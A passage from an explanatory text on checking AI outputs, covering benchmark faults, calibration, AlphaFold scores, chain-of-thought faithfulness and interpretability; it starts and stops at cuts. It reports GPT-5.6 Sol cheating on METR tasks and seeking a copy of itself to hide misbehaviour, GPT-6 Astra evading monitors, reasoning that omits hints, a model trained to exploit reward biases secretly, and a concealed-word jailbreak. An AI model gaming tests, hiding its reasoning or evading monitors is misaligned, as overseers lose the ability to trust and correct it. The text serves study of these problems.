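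In 2022, Epic released a redesigned second version that each health system can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it did better than the old version at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

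Unlike a body temperature of 39 °C, a given score from the new version can mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At these settings, 13% of Michigan's alerts and 25% of Emory's would be correct.

Once a hospital acts on the alerts, the alerts can also affect the test of their accuracy. A doctor who sees one may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on such orders, so an alert could make itself more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. A cold thermometer also changes what it measures by cooling the liquid around it, but a chemist can calculate the change.

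### Faults in the answer key

Testing the model on the right patients is not enough, because someone must also decide which of them had sepsis, and hospitals use several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system without showing clinicians the scores. They then marked the same scores against three definitions:

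| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting the quality of hospital care | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was the same in every row. The chemist did not have this problem with her platinum thermometer, because physicists agree on what temperature is.

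Programming might seem easier to mark than medicine, because a program either passes a test or fails it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and the existing code, and has to write a repair. Hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones.

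SWE-bench Verified still contained many faulty problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The company found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

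The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for example, tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. A model that solved the problem but gave its function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. In one case, the description covered only a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

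Because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share of faulty problems in the benchmark would be 16.4%. The selection also made it easier to find tests that reject correct repairs, since those tests cause models to fail. Tests that accept wrong repairs would mostly be among the problems that models pass, which OpenAI did not audit.

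These faults change what the scores mean. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and someone unaware of the faults could have blamed the models for the slow progress. The makers of Hubble's mirror had made a similar mistake when they trusted the null corrector over the equipment that disagreed with it.

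OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it seems to have similar trouble. NeuronFeed, a news-summary site, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems.

### When a system responds to its test

The OpenAI audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from release notes about which version of the software had introduced this setting. Each leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems, which had appeared in its training data.

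If a language model's training text included the test, a good score may show only that the model has stored the answers. Thermometers don't have this problem, because testing one in ice doesn't make its later readings of ice more accurate. Testers of language models can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private.

Keeping questions private does not help if a model can get at the answers during the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run into this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs rather than the time the model takes.

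To calculate the horizon, METR times human experts on a set of tasks and runs each model on the same tasks several times. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write this curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* a number that sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks.

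In June, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted intermediate work with hidden code that revealed the tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

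| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In an earlier note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models.

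Each scoring rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

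METR can only apply these rules to cheating that it detects. METR reports that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, and that OpenAI had seen it try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that people would notice worse behaviour too. But METR may become more worried if a future model shows far less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The outputs alone might not show whether it had done so or was in fact misbehaving less.

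People have also built machines that behave differently during tests. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first signs by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and explain what it did. But nobody is known to have programmed GPT-5.6 Sol to look for hidden answers. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

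### Asking the same question again

Even an accurate error rate describes a set of answers as a whole. The chemist wants to know whether to believe one answer, the chatbot's figure of 39.8 °C for gallium. If she has no handbook, she can ask the chatbot again and see whether the figure changes.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because the dates differ, someone who doesn't know his birthday can tell that at least two are wrong. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Regnault used the same reasoning when he rejected mercury thermometers because they disagreed with one another.

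In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a way to automate this check. Their method asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. It groups them by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer. A wide spread was a fairly good sign of error, with an average AUC of about 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

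The method misses any error that the model repeats consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the right answer is 1. The variation was some sign of error, but the most common answer would still have been wrong.

### Confidence calibration

The chemist can also ask the chatbot how confident it is. The reply is useful only if the chatbot is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

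Suppose a tester collects 100 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence and finds that 72 are right. The model is overconfident by 18 percentage points. If the stated confidence were accurate, about 90 answers would be right, give or take 3, so a result of 72 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The expected calibration error summarises calibration over a range of confidence levels. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the same model also gave 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 56 were right, the gaps would be 18 and 4 points and the expected calibration error would be 11 points.

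A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is uninformative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer. If it states 72% and is right 72% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. A useful confidence score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which an AUC can measure.

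Many researchers therefore use the Brier score, which reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence and 0.04 for one given with 20% confidence.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring language models encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

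Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70. It ranks higher, although it gave 30 wrong answers. A developer who trains and selects models for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

Kalai's team propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers lose points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one deducts 3, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Under this rule, the cautious model still scores 60 and the one that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20. Few benchmarks reward caution. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names only WildBench as giving partial credit for expressing uncertainty, and even under its marking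 guide, "I don't know" can score below an answer with minor false claims.

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of models' false answers, which scoring does not explain, to the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The chemist therefore has reason to be more careful with an obscure alloy than with gallium, whose melting point appears in many documents, though this argument does not explain why her chatbot got gallium wrong.

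### How well current models are calibrated

Results from 2026 vary considerably between models and tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its ratings were between 90 and 100, so a user could learn little from the differences between them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident on a version with buried evidence.

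*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. Even a fairly accurate model can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. With four options per question, a random guesser that always states 25% scores about 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% scores 0.30. Two models did better than the person who took the same test. Calibration was generally better in larger models, but not always in newer ones.

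A model may also have to judge beforehand whether it can do a task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. The model then gave a probability for each and tried to solve them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 9 of them (10.3%).

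The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing between problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The overall gap is partly due to the design, because the model chose the problems itself and its list would naturally include many it had overrated. Two further answers were correct only because the researchers' wording had left out a condition of the original problem, and the team did not count them.

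Training can improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, a model made most of its errors with low rather than high confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. There is also some evidence that models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside several models that was almost unrelated to the signal for stated confidence. A user who sees only the outputs cannot read this accuracy signal.

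These figures come from particular sets of questions, so they depend on the same assumption as the 3/*n* bound. Calibration can change on new cases, as it did when D'Amour's team tested their retinal networks on images from a new camera.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

Scientists already rely on confidence scores on a very large scale when they use predicted protein structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, it had predicted over 200 million structures by 2024. The main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, most of them determined by experiment, so researchers can directly check only a tiny share of the predictions, and most users accept a prediction without testing it.

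AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the prediction would agree with an experimental structure on a measure called lDDT. To calculate lDDT for one amino acid, a program takes the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours in the experimental structure, finds the percentage of them that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström, written Å, is a tenth of a nanometre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.) If the percentages are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the lDDT is 75.

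A score of 90 is therefore not a 90% probability that the prediction is right. It is a forecast of a measurable quantity, and researchers can test it like any other forecast. In 2021, John Jumper and colleagues, who built AlphaFold 2, compared the scores with 10,795 protein chains from recent experiments. The best-fitting line was

actual lDDT = 0.997 × predicted lDDT − 1.17

so a predicted 90 corresponded to an actual value of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which means that individual chains could still differ noticeably from the line.

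Users often need to know how far out of place a part of the protein may be. The developers of Phenix, a software package for working out structures from experimental data, have published these figures:

| AlphaFold's score | Median error in position | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

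The scores clearly separate better predictions from worse ones. They are also good for identifying stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape, which usually score below 50. But one in ten of the positions with the highest scores is wrong by more than 2 Å, which can mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket of the protein.

Experimental structures also vary. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues found a median difference of 1.0 Å between AlphaFold's predictions and the matching experimental structures, and 0.6 Å between experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Part of AlphaFold's apparent error may therefore come from the conditions of the experiment, and a protein's structure in a living cell may also differ from its structure in a crystal.

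Each score applies to one amino acid and its surroundings, so two halves of a protein can both have high scores while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold estimates errors in their relative position separately, in the predicted aligned error, which a user who looks only at the main score will miss.

The scores are least helpful when a protein has more than one stable shape. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that switch between two known folds. It produced one fold but not the other in 94% of its predictions. Its scores were moderate to high for 74% of the amino acids in the regions that switch. A high score there may be accurate for the fold that AlphaFold predicted, but the user cannot tell from it that the protein has another.

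## Tracing a wrong output to its cause

The chemist knows from a handbook that the chatbot's melting point for gallium, 39.8 °C, is 10 degrees too high. She wants to know why it gave that figure, because the cause affects which of its other answers she should doubt. A misprint in one training document might affect gallium alone, while a fault in how the model writes numbers could affect every melting point. NASA's board traced all of Hubble's blurred images to a single fault, a misplaced lens.

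How far an investigator can trace a wrong output depends on her access to the model. Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons, or change the question and compare the answers. But she generally needs the weights to measure the influence of every part of the input or to follow the calculation inside the model.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, and it often improves the answers. If the steps also showed how the model arrived at 39.8, the chemist could simply read them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful when the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

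Researchers can plant a possible cause for a model's answer and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes an experiment that added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. When models switched to the suggested answer, as they sometimes did, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model from the same company.

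Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got lower figures in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models and versions, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular wrong answer. If a model changed to that answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

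This happened in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, with no clear advantage for larger models. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
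| An expert believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% and 59% in two other experiments. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed between studies, and that his judge used a looser standard for acknowledgement. The choice of judge can change the rate substantially. For Qwen3.5-27B, a check that accepted almost any mention of the hint gave a rate of 98.9%, while a judge that counted only reasoning that depended on the hint gave 68.3%. Some apparent failures to acknowledge a hint may not be real failures, since a model can switch to the hinted answer by chance and then has no influence to acknowledge.

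Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for contradictions between answers. For example, the chemist could ask whether gallium melts at a higher temperature than caesium and, in a separate conversation, whether caesium melts at a higher temperature than gallium. If the chatbot answers yes both times and gives a plausible chemical argument each time, at least one of the arguments cannot be what led to the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not completely faithful.

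If a misprinted table appears in the chatbot's reasoning, the chemist has a possible cause to investigate, but she can conclude very little if nothing unusual appears there.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

Developers also check chains of thought for misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read them. They call a model "monitorable" to the extent that such a reader can work out what it did and why. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in what the model's chain of thought reveals "substantial".

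In some of the tests, as in the hint experiments, the testers change something in the model's task and check whether a reader of its reasoning can tell that the change affected the answer. OpenAI found that most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. Much of the difference disappeared when the testers compared chains of thought of equal length. But in two sets of tests, one about health questions and one about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to read even when it wrote more. The planted change shifted its answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of the change.

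Astra's final answers improved in some respects. In the same health test, they mentioned the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A patient reading only Astra's answer would therefore have had a better chance of learning what influenced it, even though OpenAI's staff would have found less in the reasoning.

Astra also needs written reasoning less than earlier models did. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. More of the work may therefore happen in the weights and never appear as text that someone tracing an error could read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, but found that it could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. OpenAI also judged Astra less likely than its predecessor to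 break safety restrictions.

Astra is a looped transformer, which means it can pass data through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. One change OpenAI measured was Astra's greater ability to control what its chain of thought contains. The company is fairly confident that the looped design did not cause this change, but it is still investigating what did.

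Testers' access to a model's reasoning also varies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it used an older model for part of its comparison.

### Changing the question

The chemist can learn more by asking for gallium's melting point in kelvins. The correct answer is about 303 K, while the wrong answer of 39.8 °C converts to about 313 K. If the chatbot reliably gives 303 K, the model contains the correct value and the fault probably lies in how it produces the Celsius figure. If it gives 313 K, the error affects both scales, but she still cannot tell whether the model stored that value or converted it from 39.8 °C.

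She should change one thing at a time and ask each version several times, because the answer may vary by chance. If the chatbot searched the web before answering, she can switch the search off and ask again. If the error disappears every time, it probably came from a page the chatbot found. This is one of the easier causes to confirm, because she can read the page.

This method does not rely on the model's account of itself. In the hint experiments, comparing the answers with and without the hint revealed its influence even when the model's stated reasoning omitted it. Winkler's team used the same approach when they cropped surgical ink out of photographs of moles, but they already suspected that the ink was influencing the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying an idea about what a model has learned, which is usually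 easy, and discovering what it has learned without starting from such an idea.

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular cause soon has too many possibilities to test. Even an input with only 20 removable parts gives her more than a million combinations. A photograph has millions of pixels, and the effect of one region may depend on what is in another.

### Maps of influential pixels

A person with the weights can assess the influence of all the pixels in one step. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and displays the results as a map with the most influential pixels in the brightest colours. If the eye clinic's network wrongly reports diabetic retinopathy and the map is brightest where a smear on the lens appears in the image, the smear is a likely cause.

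In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a sanity check for such maps. They used several methods to make maps for a trained image-recognition network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and made the maps again. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so any map that explains the network's answers should change a great deal.

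The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomised the layers nearest the output. They still traced the outline of the object in the photograph, much as a simple edge-finding program would. This is like a thermometer still showing 20 °C after someone has emptied its bulb. Maps from the simplest method and from Grad-CAM, another popular method, did change.

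A doctor could easily find a faulty map convincing, because it would outline a retinal haemorrhage whether or not the network had used it. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the check, pointing out that randomising the later layers leaves strong signals from the earlier ones in place, so even a good map should still look partly the same.

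*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) lists several findings against methods that explain a network after training. Many of these methods give unstable results. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some of the most widely used ones, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the retinal network's output depends only on the brightness of the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 10. The output is 0.2 at brightness 0, rises to 0.8 at brightness 6 and falls back to 0.6 at brightness 8. Methods of this kind explain a result by comparing it with a reference, here a black image. For a photograph at brightness 8 they credit the brightness with

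0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4

This is correct as a comparison with a black image. But a technician might read it as "less brightness would lower the output". If they then darken the photograph to a brightness of 6, the output will rise to 0.8.

Oh still defends these methods for scientific work, as long as researchers treat the results as approximations and test them. Methods designed for a specific question also do better than general ones. On this view, the map of the smeared photograph is a reason to clean the lens and take another picture, and the second picture is the evidence. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up on reading the cause directly from the map. It also covers only models that make predictions for science, and Oh explicitly excludes generative models such as chatbots.

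### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They could not read its units one at a time because of superposition, so they used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This method traces the steps in a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original with more readable components.

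The replacement has 30 million features, and the researchers labelled the relevant ones by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given question, a program graphs which features activated which others, leaving out the weaker connections. The replacement does not match the original exactly, so the graph also includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model to see whether the output changes as predicted.

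One of their questions was 36 + 59. They found two sets of steps running side by side:

1. In the rough calculation, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
2. In the exact calculation, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

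Someone could use this description to make a good guess about the cause of an error. An answer of 85 would suggest a fault in the rough calculation, and an answer of 94 would suggest a fault in the exact one.

The researchers found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active where no one had asked for a sum. In one case, the model had to fill in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. They had predicted the new last digit from the label "9 plus 9", which is strong evidence that they had understood the original feature correctly.

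They also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the tracing showed no sign that the model had used it. The researchers checked that the features were the same when the question was part of this longer conversation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts in which people explain it, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever method made its predictions more accurate. If this is right, the model could give a false account of its addition without trying to deceive anyone. The chatbot's explanation of its gallium answer may likewise be a good imitation of how a chemist would explain such a figure.

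### Two errors traced inside the same model

Lindsey's team also traced some answers that were wrong or had no proper basis. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate such a cosine directly, but its written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final result 4. The correct cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.

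The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, 4. Features for the 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested other final answers, the written steps led to those instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct value whatever answer they suggested.

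This is the kind of result the chemist would like for gallium. It identifies a cause that the written reasoning concealed, and two different experiments support it. The explanation is incomplete because the method could not show why the model used the suggestion.

The other case concerns invented facts. Anthropic reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

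They found that the same thing can happen without intervention. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. A similar error could produce a false melting point for a substance whose name is common in the training text but whose properties are rarely mentioned. This explanation is less likely for gallium, since so many documents give its melting point.

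### How often tracing works

These cases are successes that the researchers chose to publish. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer.

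A quarter is also probably too high for errors in general, because the researchers picked their prompts and often had a good idea of what they would find. In the cosine problem, for example, they knew about the suggested answer because they had put it in the prompt.

The method's design leaves some gaps. Attention determines which earlier pieces of text a language model draws on at each step. The replacement model copies this selection from the original model without showing how it was made. A graph also shows only the features that were active, so it is of little help when an error occurred because a feature was not active.

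The team met this problem when they hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked the model how to make one. The model began to comply and refused only after finishing a sentence. The graph showed where its words came from, but not why the features that lead to a refusal had stayed inactive. The researchers had to compare several prompts to form a theory that the model had not connected the word with the request to make something. They then found that activating a feature for making a bomb at the point where the word appeared could make the model refuse immediately. The chemist's case may be similar. If the model contains the correct 29.8 but did not use it, a graph of what led to 39.8 could leave out the reason.

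### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, many language models wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. That October, Kevin Meng and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, looked for the cause in Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta had published. Their tool listed the units that were most active or had the most influence on the answer, each with a short description written by another AI model.

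They included units that respond to Bible verses and to dates, including the date of the 11 September 2001 attacks. This suggested that the model may have been treating the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and, in American dates, 9/11 comes after 9/8. When the researchers switched off units of these kinds, the model answered that 9.8 was larger than 9.11.

The experiment shows that at least some of these units helped produce the wrong answer in that model. It does not establish that the model treated the numbers as verses. The question has only two possible answers, so if the model gave the wrong one a probability of 55%, almost any small disturbance might have reversed the result. A useful control is to switch off many sets of unrelated units, each the same size as the original set, and count how often the answer changes.

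The descriptions are also a weak point because, due to superposition, a unit that responds to Bible verses may also respond to things its description omits. Software versions follow the same order as verses, with 9.11 coming after 9.8, and a unit that represents this general pattern could easily receive a label about the Bible if most of the texts that activate it are biblical. The experiment also cannot show that biblical text in the training data caused the mistake. Testing that would require retraining the model without such text, and a result for Llama might not apply to the other models that made the same error.

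Engineers face some of these problems with instruments too. Replacing a part may stop a fault because the work disturbed a loose connection nearby. But engineers can usually test the old part alone, and they know what it was for.

### Finding a hidden objective

In all of these studies, the researchers started from a known error or had a good guess about its cause. An experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025 was closer to a real investigation because the investigators did not know what they were looking for.

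Marks's team first gave a language model a hidden objective. During training, developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The team added to the training text invented documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to keep quiet about it. The model also began to exploit biases that the documents mentioned but the team had not trained it to exploit. For example, it ended poems with verses about the poem itself.

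Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they searched the training data, looked at features inside the model and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

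This is a small but direct comparison of a developer's position with a user's. The teams differed in their members and methods as well as their access. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much each contributed. The data may have been unusually helpful because they included documents describing the behaviour the teams were looking for. Such documents are unlikely to exist for an error that arose by accident.

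The model's outputs could still contain clues, even though the fourth team failed. Marks's team later found that the outputs could reveal the secret when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, but not when it wrote the assistant's side. Most chatbot products do not let customers have the model write the user's side.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective affected individual answers. A feature for the invented biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of them when they removed the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the chance of an extra verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%.

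They also asked the model for the best law schools. In 42% of its answers it went on to recommend calling the emergency number if the user saw a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. After they suppressed the same features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.

The model's mention of chocolate had a more complicated cause. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model replied "chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", which suggests that the hidden objective contributed. But the graph showed stronger connections to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training had apparently also given the model a direct habit, no longer dependent on the objective, of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was food.

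## Correcting errors and checking the correction

The chemist corrects her digital thermometer by subtracting 0.8 °C from each reading. She needs to know how much too high it reads, but not why. A developer with a faulty AI system has five main options, and they require different knowledge of the cause.

| Correction | What someone must know about the cause | What may change besides the error |
|---|---|---|
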